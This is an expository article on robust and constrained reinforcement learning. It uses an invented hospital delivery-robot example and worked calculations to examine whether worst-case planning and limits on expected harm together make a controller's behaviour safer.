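# Robustness to model error and safety constraints in reinforcement learning: does combining them make behaviour safer?

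## Model error, robust planning and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A program that plans ahead also needs a model of how the world responds to each action, such as a simulator or a table of probabilities learned from past data. These models are always somewhat wrong, and a plan that looks good in the model can do damage in reality. Robust methods account for this error by choosing the plan with the best worst-case result across a set of plausible models. Constrained methods limit the harm a plan may cause on average and maximise reward within that limit.

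Researchers have combined robust planning with safety constraints since about 2020. It is an open question whether a controller that uses both behaves more safely than one that uses either alone. A separate question is whether robustness is more useful with a limit on harm than without one. Answering these questions requires exact definitions of "robust" and "safe", because papers apply the words to several different designs.

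### The decision problem and its nominal model

Suppose a hospital delivery robot carries parcels along a slippery corridor with a sharp corner, which it can take fast or slowly. The robot has used a limited number of trips to estimate how often it skids at each speed.

The usual description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). In the notation of Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, it consists of a finite set of states $\mathcal S$, a finite set of actions $\mathcal A$, a reward $r(s,a,s')$ for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$, the probabilities $P(s,a,s')$ of those moves, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to fix the odds of the next state: how the robot reached the corner makes no difference to whether it skids there. A policy $\pi$ is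 a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state, possibly with some randomisation, while a history-dependent policy may use the whole record of past states and actions. The value of a policy is its expected discounted return,

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb E^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma=0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its face value.

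An ordinary planner maximises $R(\pi,\hat P)$ for a single set of transition probabilities $\hat P$, the nominal model. Model error is the difference between $\hat P$ and the real probabilities. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) trace it in robots to imperfect equations of motion, payloads with unknown mass distributions, and other agents whose plans are unknown. For the delivery robot, a few hundred fast trips are too few to estimate the frequency of a rare skid precisely. Its simulator may assume constant friction when the real floor has wet patches. Its tyres wear down, and the cleaners may switch to another floor wax after the robot has finished collecting data. More trips on the same floor reduce the statistical error but not the error caused by a later change of wax.

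These errors matter because the best policy for one model can perform poorly in a slightly different one. Iyengar (2002) gave this sensitivity as the reason for the new formulation in *Robust dynamic programming*. Practitioners estimated transition probabilities from historical data and then planned as if the estimates were exact.

### Planning for the worst model in a set

A robust MDP replaces the single model with an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of transition models and judges each policy by its return under the worst of them:

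$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ R(\pi,P).$$

The idea goes back at least to work by Satia and Lave in 1973. Its modern form comes from Iyengar's report, which became a journal article in 2005, and from Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Researchers often describe the inner minimisation figuratively, as the move of an adversary, or "nature", that sees the policy and then picks the model.

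The set usually consists of all models within some distance of the nominal one. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, use the $L_1$ distance, the sum of absolute differences between two probability distributions. For each state and action they define

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{\,p:\ \lVert p-\hat P(s,a)\rVert_1\le\psi_{s,a}\,\},$$

with a radius $\psi_{s,a}$ that shrinks with the square root of the number of observed transitions. Suppose that the robot's data give a skid probability of 0.05 for the fast corner, with radius 0.20, and 0.01 for the slow corner, with radius 0.05 because the robot has taken it slowly about sixteen times as often. (These numbers, like the others for the robot, are invented.) A distance of 0.20 lets the adversary take 0.10 of probability away from good outcomes and add it to bad ones. The worst skid probabilities are therefore 0.15 for fast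 and 0.035 for slow.

**Rectangularity.** Writing the set as a separate $\mathcal P_{s,a}$ for every state and action assumes that the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one place doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. Iyengar named this assumption as the condition on which the theory depends. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. Under the weaker s-rectangularity, it chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) credits the (s,a) version to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, and the s version to Wiesemann and colleagues in 2013.

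Real uncertainty is often not rectangular. A rubbery floor coating slows the robot on the straight, and a waxed one makes it skid at the corner. If the same coating covers the whole corridor, the robot can't face both problems. A rectangular set still includes a model with rubber on the straight and wax at the corner, so the robot prepares for an impossible floor. Researchers accept this excess caution because rectangularity makes computation easier. Grand-Clément shows that without it, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known or expected. With s-rectangularity, the adversary's problem becomes an ordinary MDP whose "actions" are transition probabilities, and the standard algorithms apply.

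**The robust Bellman equation.** For an (s,a)-rectangular set, the best worst-case value $V(s)$ of each state satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal A}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big].$$

An algorithm solves it by repeated backups, each of which recomputes the value of a state from the current values of the states that may follow it. In the corner example, $\gamma=0.9$, the value of having rounded the corner is 10, and a skid ends the delivery with value 0. The slow option has an immediate reward of −0.5 for lost time, and the fast option has an immediate reward of 0.

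An ordinary backup uses the nominal probabilities. Fast is worth $0.9\times(0.95\times10)=8.55$ and slow is worth $-0.5+0.9\times(0.99\times10)=8.41$, so the robot takes the corner fast. The robust backup instead evaluates each action under the distribution in the set with the lowest expected value, which here is the one with the most skids. The value of fast falls to $0.9\times(0.85\times10)=7.65$, while the value of slow falls only to $-0.5+0.9\times(0.965\times10)\approx8.19$. The backup stores 8.19 as the new value of the corner, with slow as its action. Robust value iteration repeats this update for every state. Iyengar proved that each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the values converge to the unique solution.

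Robust planning adds only a minimisation inside each backup. In *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui reduce this minimisation to a search over a single number for sets built on relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Robust planning with these sets then takes more computation than ordinary planning by a logarithmic factor. The two groups reached these results at about the same time and did not quite agree on who deserved credit. Iyengar acknowledged that Nilim and El Ghaoui had the efficient computations first, but objected that they had written down the recursion without recognising the importance of rectangularity.

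**Static and dynamic models.** Rectangularity over time also lets the adversary pick a new distribution each time the robot returns to the corner. Iyengar calls this the dynamic model and contrasts it with a static one, in which the adversary chooses only once. The two give the same worst-case value for a stationary policy, but the values can differ when the policy has memory. In an example from Grand-Clément, a decision-maker repeatedly chooses between two actions. There are only two possible models: in one, the first action leads to a good state and the second to a bad one, and in the other the outcomes are swapped. A policy without memory can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, which guarantees a return of about 2.37 at $\gamma=0.9$. A policy that tosses the coin once, then repeats the action if it led to the good state and switches if it didn't, guarantees about 4.29. A robot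 on a fixed floor could learn from its first skid in the same way. The standard robust planner gives up this advantage because its guarantee has to cover a floor that changes between visits.

### Limiting a separate cost

Robust planning as described so far has only one measure of success. If a skid is bad for people standing nearby and makes little difference to delivery times, a robust planner has no reason to avoid it. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, but then someone has to decide in advance how many deliveries a collision is worth. The constrained MDP, for which Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the usual reference, keeps harm in an account of its own. It adds a cost $c(s,a,s')$, separate from the reward, and a limit $d$ on its expected total:

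$$\max_\pi R(\pi,\hat P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi,\hat P)=\mathbb E^{\pi,\hat P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d.$$

For the robot, let each skid cost 1 at the moment it happens, and let the limit be 0.10 skids per delivery.

This limit applies to an average, so a robot that meets its limit of 0.10 may still hit something on one delivery in ten. That is a fairly weak notion of safety. Brunke and colleagues rank safety by level. The strongest level requires the system to respect its constraints at every step, and the next requires it to do so with a stated probability. Expected-cost limits belong to the lowest level, which only encourages safe behaviour. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) also lists constraints on the probability that the total cost of a run passes a threshold.

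Most learning algorithms handle the limit by turning it into a price. They form the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi,\hat P)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi,\hat P)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge0,$$

and alternate between two steps. One improves the policy on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. The other adjusts the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ according to how far the current policy is from the limit:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(C(\pi,\hat P)-d)\},$$

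with a small step size $\eta$. The price goes up while the policy overspends and comes down while it has allowance left. On the robot's nominal model the fast corner costs 0.05, which is under the limit, so $\lambda$ drifts to zero and the constraint has no effect. Tighten the limit to 0.03 and the fast corner overspends. The price climbs towards 3.5, where the two speeds come out equal: $8.55-3.5\times0.05$ and $8.41-3.5\times0.01$ are both 8.375. The best policy under this limit takes the corner fast half of the time, for an average cost of exactly 0.03. Constrained problems often have randomised solutions of this kind, whereas an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic one.

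The calculation used the nominal skid rates throughout. If the real rate at high speed is 0.15, the robot that met its original limit of 0.10 in the calculation exceeds it by 0.05 in the corridor. The constraint violation is this excess, measured in the environment where the policy runs.

### Putting the two together

A robust constrained MDP requires the cost limit to hold for every model in the uncertainty set. In its full form it also judges the reward at its worst:

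$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,P)\le d.$$

Russel and colleagues appear to have made the earliest proposal under this name, in 2020. They presented it as a way to combine constrained MDPs, which had been studied with known transition probabilities, and robust MDPs, which had been studied without safety constraints. Robust model predictive control is a related method from control engineering that does not use MDPs. As Brunke and colleagues describe it, the controller plans a path with a nominal model and tightens the safety limits by a margin wide enough to contain every disturbance up to a known bound, so that the real system stays within the original limits.

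The formula takes a minimum of reward and a maximum of cost over the same set of models, but the model that is worst for reward need not be the worst for cost. The rubbery floor slows the robot most, while the waxed floor causes the most skids. Russel and colleagues begin with two separate worst cases. They then note that reward and cost actually come from the same run, and simplify their algorithm to use a single model, chosen according to whether reward or cost has priority. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) also uses one adversarial model, the one that is worst for the Lagrangian as a whole. Both shortcuts save computation, but a learner that trains only against the rubbery floor has not checked its cost limit against the waxed one, even if the problem as stated requires the limit to hold on both. Model uncertainty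 also makes the Lagrangian itself less dependable. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) notes that strong duality can fail, which means that even with the best weight on cost, the Lagrangian problem may not have the same optimal value as the constrained one.

Papers also differ in what they make robust. Bossens and Nitanda remark that methods in this area give worst-case guarantees on performance, on the constraints, or on some combination. It helps to keep four designs apart:

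- *Robust reward only.* The planner maximises worst-case return and has no separate cost limit.
- *Robust reward, nominal constraint.* The planner maximises worst-case return, but checks the cost limit on the nominal model alone.
- *Robust constraint only.* The planner maximises nominal return and requires the cost limit to hold for every model in the set.
- *Both robust.* The planner takes reward and cost each at its worst, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) does in stating its problem.

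The robot's corner shows how much these can differ. We compare two versions of the problem, both still with a limit of 0.10 skids per delivery. In the first, a skid ends the delivery, as before. In the second, the robot bounces off the wall and continues a little late, so the value after a skid is 8 instead of 0. The table gives the expected number of skids under the worst model in the set for the policy each design selects.

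| Design | A skid ends the delivery | A skid only delays it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust reward only | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| Robust reward, nominal constraint | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| Robust constraint only | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both robust | 0.035 | 0.10 |

If a skid ruins the delivery, every design with a robust reward takes the corner slowly, because that gives the higher worst-case return. If a skid only delays the delivery, taking the corner fast has the higher return even in the worst case ($0.9\times(0.85\times10+0.15\times8)=8.73$, against about 8.44 for slow), so the designs without a robust constraint do so every time. Adding a constraint on the nominal model changes nothing, since the nominal cost of 0.05 is within the limit. The robust constraint allows the fast corner on at most 57 per cent of deliveries, the share at which worst-case skids reach 0.10.

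The robust constraint on its own also has a weakness. In the first column it yields more skids than the robust reward does, because driving fast raises nominal return and the planner therefore uses up the whole allowance. A cost limit does not penalise harm below the limit. A paper's report that its "robust and safe" method outperformed a baseline therefore means little unless the reader knows which of the four designs it tested, and against which of the others.

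### Errors outside the transition model

The errors discussed so far are in the dynamics, the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Two other faults can produce the same accident, and the first is corrupted observation. If glare blinds the robot's camera, the robot may register the corner as the straight and take the action suited to the straight. An uncertainty set over transitions does not cover this, because the policy in a robust MDP still receives the true state. For this reason, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez broaden their definition of robust reinforcement learning to include uncertainty in all the information that an agent receives.

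The other fault is a wrong cost function. Brunke and colleagues distinguish the dynamics, the objective and the constraints, each of which the designer may know only in part. Planning that is robust to transition error still uses the cost function as specified. If the robot's cost function counts collisions with walls but not patients forced to jump aside, a policy can satisfy its limit under every model in the set and still repeatedly frighten people. Enlarging the set would make the robot more careful about walls, but not about people. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez therefore include two further requirements in their definition of safe reinforcement learning: a reward function that matches the real aim of the task, and a means for people to intervene.

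## How a safety limit can raise, cancel or leave unchanged the benefit of robustness

To find out whether a limit on harm makes robustness more useful, one has to compare four policies. An ordinary planner, which trusts the nominal model, solves the problem once without the limit and once with it, and a robust planner does the same. Each resulting policy $\pi$ has a worst-case harm,

$$H(\pi)=\max_{P\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,P),$$

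which is its highest expected cost under any model in the uncertainty set. Write $H_{\text{ord}}$ and $H_{\text{rob}}$ for the worst-case harm of the two planners' policies without a limit, and $H^{d}_{\text{ord}}$ and $H^{d}_{\text{rob}}$ for the same quantities under a limit $d$. The benefit of robustness is the harm it saves, and the interaction is the change in that benefit when the limit comes in:

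$$B=H_{\text{ord}}-H_{\text{rob}},\qquad B^{d}=H^{d}_{\text{ord}}-H^{d}_{\text{rob}},\qquad I=B^{d}-B.$$

A positive $I$ is amplification. A negative $I$ is substitution: the limit already does some of the work that robustness would otherwise have done. Rearranging the terms gives

$$I=(H_{\text{rob}}-H^{d}_{\text{rob}})-(H_{\text{ord}}-H^{d}_{\text{ord}}),$$

so the interaction is also the harm that the limit saves a robust planner, minus the harm that it saves an ordinary one. Whether limits help robustness and whether robustness helps limits are therefore the same question.

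To measure how a safety limit changes the benefit of robustness, an experiment has to include four policies: one with neither, one with only robustness, one with only the limit, and one with both. Russel and colleagues tested their method on a stock-ordering problem but left out the policy with only the limit, so the change cannot be calculated from their results.

### Three choices of route

Suppose the hospital robot must pick one route for a single delivery. A collision counts as 1 toward the safety limit, so a route's expected total is its collision probability, or hazard. The uncertainty set lets up to 0.10 of probability move among outcomes that the nominal model already allows. The rewards are known, as Grand-Clément also mostly assumes. Unless stated otherwise, the limit is 0.10 and the robust planner uses the worst-case values of both expected reward and hazard. The routes and their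 numbers are invented, so they can prove that an effect is possible but can't show how often it occurs.

In the first case, route X crosses a crowded lobby and has a reward of 14 and a hazard of 0.30. Route Y has a reward of 10 and a hazard of 0.05. Route Z runs through an empty service tunnel and has a reward of 8 and no hazard. The reward is the same whether or not the robot hits anyone, so planning for a higher hazard does not change the robust planner's choice. Without a limit, both planners take X, and the benefit of robustness is 0. With the limit, X is too dangerous for either planner. The ordinary planner takes Y because its nominal hazard of 0.05 is acceptable, although the real hazard may be as high as 0.15. The robust planner applies the limit to 0.15, so it rejects Y and takes Z. The benefit of robustness rises from 0 to 0.15.

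This gain comes entirely from checking the limit on the worst-case model. Of the four designs, the one with a robust reward and a nominal constraint would choose Y here, as the ordinary planner does. A planner without a limit has no limit to make robust, so the comparison could seem unfair. But that difference explains why the limit increases the benefit of robustness. The reward in this case doesn't count collisions, so the robust planner avoids them only because of the limit.

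The result also depends on where the limit lies. The routes stay the same in the next table, and only the limit changes.

| Limit on hazard | Ordinary planner | Robust planner | Benefit of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Z | Z | 0 |
| 0.05 to just under 0.15 | Y | Z | 0.15 |
| 0.15 to just under 0.30 | Y | Y | 0 |
| 0.30 to just under 0.40 | X | Y | 0.25 |
| 0.40 or more | X | X | 0 |

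Robustness helps only if some attractive route meets the safety limit under the nominal model but violates it under the worst-case model. An experimenter who tested only a limit of 0.20 would conclude that constraints and robustness do not interact, but at 0.35 would find that the constraint greatly increases the benefit of robustness.

In the second case, a crash reduces the delivery reward to 0. Route R has a reward of 12 and a crash probability of 0.05 under the nominal model. Route C has a reward of 11 and no crash risk. The ordinary planner values R at $0.95\times12=11.4$ and takes it, with a worst-case hazard of 0.15. The robust planner uses that worst-case hazard, so it values R at $0.85\times12=10.2$ and takes C. A limit of 0.10 changes neither choice, because R meets it under the nominal model and the robust planner already avoids R. The benefit of robustness is 0.15 with or without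 the limit, so there is no interaction. A limit of 0.04 forces the ordinary planner to take C as well, so robustness adds no benefit and the interaction is −0.15.

The third case shows that robustness can raise the hazard. Route F always gives a reward of 10, but it passes a busy waiting room, so its hazard is 0.05 on the nominal model and 0.15 on the worst model. Route S uses an unreliable lift and endangers nobody. Its reward is 12 with probability 0.9 and 0 if the lift sticks. The ordinary planner values S at 10.8 and chooses it. A planner with a robust reward assumes the lift works with probability only 0.8, values S at $0.8\times12=9.6$, and switches to F. This guarantees its reward but endangers the people in the waiting room. A limit checked on the nominal model doesn't prevent the switch, because F's hazard of 0.05 is within the limit. A limit checked on the worst model excludes F,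 so the robot takes the lift.

The next table lists the worst-case hazard of all the policies.

| Case | Neither | Limit only | Robustness only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0 | +0.15 |
| R, C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R, C with limit 0.04 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| F, S, limit checked on nominal model | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| F, S, limit checked on worst model | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | +0.15 |

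The sign of the interaction is a poor guide to safety. With F and S, the interaction is positive in the last row, but the robust planner does no better than the ordinary one, because the limit has only undone the harm that robustness caused. With R and C under the tight limit, the interaction is negative, although both planners with a limit are perfectly safe. The combination is safer than both robustness alone and the limit alone only among X, Y and Z.

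The size of the benefit also depends on the shape of the uncertainty set. If the set also allowed collisions where the nominal model has none, the tunnel route Z would have a worst-case hazard of 0.10. It would still meet the limit, but the benefit in the first case would fall from 0.15 to 0.05.

### Plans that use up the allowance

Among X, Y and Z, the ordinary planner exceeded the limit because its best permitted route was so close to it that a modest error was enough. In one-off choices, it is partly luck whether the best permitted option lies that close, but in a constrained MDP, where policies can randomise, it almost always does. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that if every reward-maximising policy breaks the limit, then every optimal constrained policy has a cost of exactly $d$.

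Suppose the best permitted policy had a cost below $d$. Some policy outside the limit earns more reward, so we could blend a little of it into the permitted one by mixing the discounted frequencies with which the two policies take each action in each state. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, so the reward would rise in proportion to the blend, and a small enough blend would keep the cost under $d$. This contradicts the assumption that the original policy was the best permitted one.

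In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) name the theorem's condition. They call a policy tempting if it earns more than the best permitted policy, and they show that every tempting policy breaks the limit. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) uses the same definition and points out that without tempting policies the problem reduces to ordinary reward maximisation, so the limit has no effect.

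*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) measures how the incentive to use up a safety allowance changes with the limit, in a task of choosing between controllers. The selection rule with the lowest loss, ignoring the constraint, overshoots by about 2.0 cm on average, so limits looser than that have no effect. No rule gets below about 0.44 cm. Tightening the limit from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raises the optimal loss from 0.116 to 0.292. It also raises the Lagrange multiplier, which is the loss saved per extra centimetre of allowance, from 0.11 to 6.04, so the incentive to use the last bit of allowance is about 55 times as strong at the tight limit.

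Randomising changes the route examples quite a lot. With X, Y and Z and a limit of 0.10, the ordinary planner sends the robot along X on 20 per cent of deliveries and along Y on the rest, which brings the nominal hazard to exactly 0.10 and the worst-case hazard to 0.20. The robust planner uses X on a quarter of deliveries and Z otherwise, for a worst-case hazard of exactly 0.10. (It mixes Z with X instead of Y because X adds more pay over Z per unit of worst-case hazard: $6/0.40=15$, against $2/0.15\approx13.3$ for Y.) The benefit of robustness is now 0.10, and it has this value at every limit from 0.05 to 0.30. The gaps in the first table came from forcing the robot to commit to one route. If both planners use their whole allowance, then $H^{d}_{\text{rob}}=d$ and

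$$B^{d}=H^{d}_{\text{ord}}-d,$$

which means that the benefit of robustness equals the worst constraint violation of the ordinary plan.

Substitution mostly disappears when the planner may randomise. With R and C and the limit of 0.04, an ordinary planner then takes the risky route on 80 per cent of deliveries. Its worst-case hazard is 0.12, three times the limit, and the interaction is −0.03 instead of −0.15. Randomising also weakens the repair in the lift example. The robust planner with a worst-case limit now takes F on two thirds of deliveries and has a hazard of 0.10, while the ordinary planner's is still zero. A tight limit on the nominal model is thus an unreliable replacement for robustness, and a worst-case limit doesn't fully correct a robust reward that leads the planner towards danger.

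Small errors can make optimal plans break their constraints outside reinforcement learning too. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 linear programs (problems with a linear objective and linear constraints) from a standard collection. Slight changes in the data could make the optimal solutions severely infeasible. Robust solutions avoided this and gave up almost nothing in the objective. A constrained MDP with a known model can be written as a linear program, so the comparison is fairly close, but safety may require giving up more of the objective there.

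Simulations provide direct evidence about errors in the dynamics. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) trained a constrained learner on ten simulated control tasks until it met its safety limit in expectation. They then froze the policy and changed the simulator's physical parameters. The further the parameters moved from their training values, the more the policy tended to exceed its limit.

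A single decision probably understates the problem, because errors accumulate over a run. Liu and colleagues bound this accumulation for errors in what the agent observes. If $\epsilon$ is the size of the observation error, $K$ measures how sharply the policy reacts to a change in its input, and $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step, then for small errors their bound on the excess over the limit is at most about

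$$\frac{2K\epsilon\, c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor multiplying $K\epsilon\,c_{\max}$ is 200 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 20,000 at $\gamma=0.99$. These figures come from an upper bound, so actual violations may be far smaller, but they show why an error too small to notice in one step can matter over a long task.

Learned policies do not always reach the theorem's exact optimum, because training is approximate and can stop early. In the one navigation task that Fan and colleagues tested, two existing methods settled well inside the limit, and the new method obtained more reward by moving up to it. Leaving part of the allowance unused reduces reward, but it also leaves room for some model error. A better optimiser removes that accidental margin, so progress in constrained optimisation may well increase the need for robustness.

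A limit on average cost allows single episodes to exceed it even when the model is exactly right, so counting those episodes doesn't measure model error. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports on policies trained with an average cost budget of 25. In all but one type of navigation task, their cost exceeded 25 in more than 30 per cent of episodes.

### Harm that costs no reward

A robust reward protected people in the example with R and C because a crash also destroyed the parcel. Whether it makes a difference depends on the size of that loss. Suppose a crash on route R reduces pay by $k$, so that R pays 12 without a crash and $12-k$ with one, while C still pays 11. The ordinary planner takes R when $12-0.05k>11$, or $k$ below 20. The robust planner takes R when $12-0.15k>11$, or $k$ below about 6.7. Robustness in reward therefore changes the choice of route only for losses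 between about 6.7 and 20, since both planners take R when the loss is smaller and C when it is larger.

Subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward could put the loss in this range, but the range depends on the reward of every alternative route. A robust constraint works at any $k$, including 0.

The lift example has a different fault. Pay was uncertain on the harmless route and certain on the dangerous one, so the planner's caution about pay pushed it towards danger. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked trained policies by slightly falsifying their observations. An attack designed to reduce reward did so quite well but largely failed to raise the cost of constraint violations, and in one task it did less harm than random noise. Their explanation is that an agent that performs badly may also stay away from risky regions. An attack that *increased* reward was much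 more dangerous. For a simulated car rewarded for speed, it raised violation cost from 0.16 to 184 but also raised reward from 561 to 625, so anyone monitoring only the reward would have seen an improvement.

They also tried training methods as defences. One was a robust training technique that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to preserve reward, which they applied to a learner that already had a cost limit. Under the attack that maximises cost, it reduced the violation cost of the speeding car from 184 to 14 but raised that of a car driving in circles from 39 to 126. Over six tasks, the cost was lower in two and higher in four. In two of those four, both with a walking robot, the increase was small compared with the variation between runs.

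Training against the cost-maximising attack kept the violation cost at 3 or less under that attack in all six tasks, though it reached 13 in one of them under the reward-maximising attack. The training also reduced reward in the absence of any attack, by between 10 and 56 per cent relative to the undefended learner. These experiments concern false observations rather than errors in the dynamics, so they support the argument about alignment only by analogy.

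Mankowitz and colleagues ran a similar test with errors in the dynamics. They gave variants of two algorithms a cost limit and measured the average excess over it in simulators with altered physics. Making only the reward robust barely changed the excess, which was 0.17 instead of 0.18 with one algorithm and stayed at 0.19 with the other. Making only the constraint robust reduced it to 0.11 and 0.12.

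## What the theorems guarantee and where they stop

The delivery robot's problems are small enough to solve by hand. For larger problems, theorems can bound a policy's worst-case harm without listing every case. The central guarantee is simple and quite strong, but finding a good policy that satisfies it is much harder.

### A guarantee in two steps

Let $P^\star$ be the real transition model, and suppose a planner returns a policy $\pi$ whose worst-case cost is within the limit. If $P^\star$ belongs to the uncertainty set, then

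$$C(\pi,P^\star)\ \le\ \max_{P\in\mathcal P}C(\pi,P)\ \le\ d.$$

The first inequality holds because the maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. The second is the robust constraint. The argument does not require $\pi$ to be optimal or even good.

The argument requires the set of models to contain the real one. Under a robust limit of 0.10 skids per delivery, the hospital robot takes the corner fast on 57 per cent of deliveries. If the real skid rates are 0.12 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed, it averages about 0.077 skids per delivery and the guarantee holds. If a new floor wax raises the rates to 0.25 and 0.035, the fast rate lies outside the set and the robot averages about 0.16, above the limit. When a statistical method builds a set that contains the real model with 95 per cent probability, the guarantee holds with the same probability. How often learned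 sets contain the real model is an empirical question, discussed in the section on planners that learn their own model. Adding models to a set that contains the real one never removes it, so a rectangular set that includes many impossible floors is wasteful but still safe.

The guarantee also requires a correct cost function, the existence of a policy that satisfies the robust limit, and a planner that solves the inner maximisation well enough. A search that keeps the worst model it finds can only underestimate the true maximum, and if it falls short by $\eta$, the guarantee weakens from $d$ to $d+\eta$.

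### A safety margin instead of a set

A designer could also keep the nominal model and lower the limit. To see by how much, suppose the real and nominal probabilities differ by at most $e$ in total variation (half the $L_1$ distance) at every state and action. Suppose also that each step costs between 0 and $\bar c$, depending only on the state and the action. Write $\hat V(s')$ for the expected future cost from state $s'$ under the nominal model. The error in the total cost is then a sum of one-step errors:

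$$C(\pi,P^\star)-C(\pi,\hat P)=\mathbb E^{\pi,P^\star}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\sum_{s'}\big(P^\star(s_t,a_t,s')-\hat P(s_t,a_t,s')\big)\hat V(s')\Big].$$

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give the version of this identity for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Each inner sum is the effect of moving at most $e$ of probability from some next states to others. Future costs lie between 0 and $\bar c/(1-\gamma)$, so one such move changes the expected future cost by at most $e\bar c/(1-\gamma)$. The weights $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

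$$\big|C(\pi,P^\star)-C(\pi,\hat P)\big|\ \le\ \Delta=\frac{\gamma\, e\,\bar c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $e=0.01$ and $\bar c=1$, the nominal estimate can be off by 0.9 at $\gamma=0.9$, where the largest possible total is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$ it can be off by 99 out of 100. (If the cost also depends on the next state, as the robot's skids do, the factor $\gamma$ in the numerator drops out and the figures become 1 and 100.)

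These figures are upper bounds, but they are not overly pessimistic. Suppose the nominal model predicts no harm, but each step actually carries a 1 per cent chance of entering a permanent state that causes 1 unit of harm per step. The expected discounted harm is then 0.83 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 50 at $\gamma=0.99$, which is about half the maximum possible in a task that long.

A nominal planner with the limit $d-\Delta$ has the same guarantee as a robust planner with the limit $d$, and it needs no adversary. The bound also means that if the robust planner's worst-case cost equals $d$, the benefit of robustness is at most $\Delta$, because it equals the worst violation of a nominal planner with the same limit.

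The margin reduces reward substantially because it is the same for every policy. When the set consists of all models within $e$ of the nominal one, no policy's worst-case cost exceeds its nominal cost by more than $\Delta$. The robust constraint therefore allows every policy that the tightened limit allows, and usually others. For the robot, the largest possible error is 0.10, so a uniform margin lowers the limit of 0.10 to zero and rules out both speeds, while the robust constraint allows both. In long tasks, the uniform margin will often exceed the limit. The main theoretical argument for robust constraints is therefore that they reach the same level of safety with less loss of reward.

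### Two worst cases in one problem

In an ordinary constrained MDP, a single model generates both reward and cost, so any standard planner can treat reward minus $\lambda$ times cost as another reward and maximise it. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) explains why this fails with an uncertainty set. The worst models for reward and cost may differ, as with the rubbery and waxed floors, and then the weighted sum is not an ordinary return under any single model.

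Using one adversary for the weighted sum restores the convenience but can miss constraint violations. For example, a policy might earn 6 with 0.02 skids on a rubbery floor and 9 with 0.12 skids on a waxed one, under a limit of 0.10 skids. An adversary that minimises reward minus $\lambda$ times skids picks the rubbery floor whenever $6-0.02\lambda<9-0.12\lambda$, that is, when $\lambda$ is below 30. A learner that starts with a small $\lambda$ therefore records 0.02 skids, which is within the limit, and lowers $\lambda$ further, so it never trains on the waxed floor, where the policy breaks the limit.

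Two separate adversaries avoid this fault, but they make a good policy harder to find. With a fixed $\lambda$, robust value iteration no longer works, because each backup uses one distribution per state and action and the problem now has two. In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that, for any reasonably well-behaved backup, choosing the action with the best backed-up value in each state is not always optimal.

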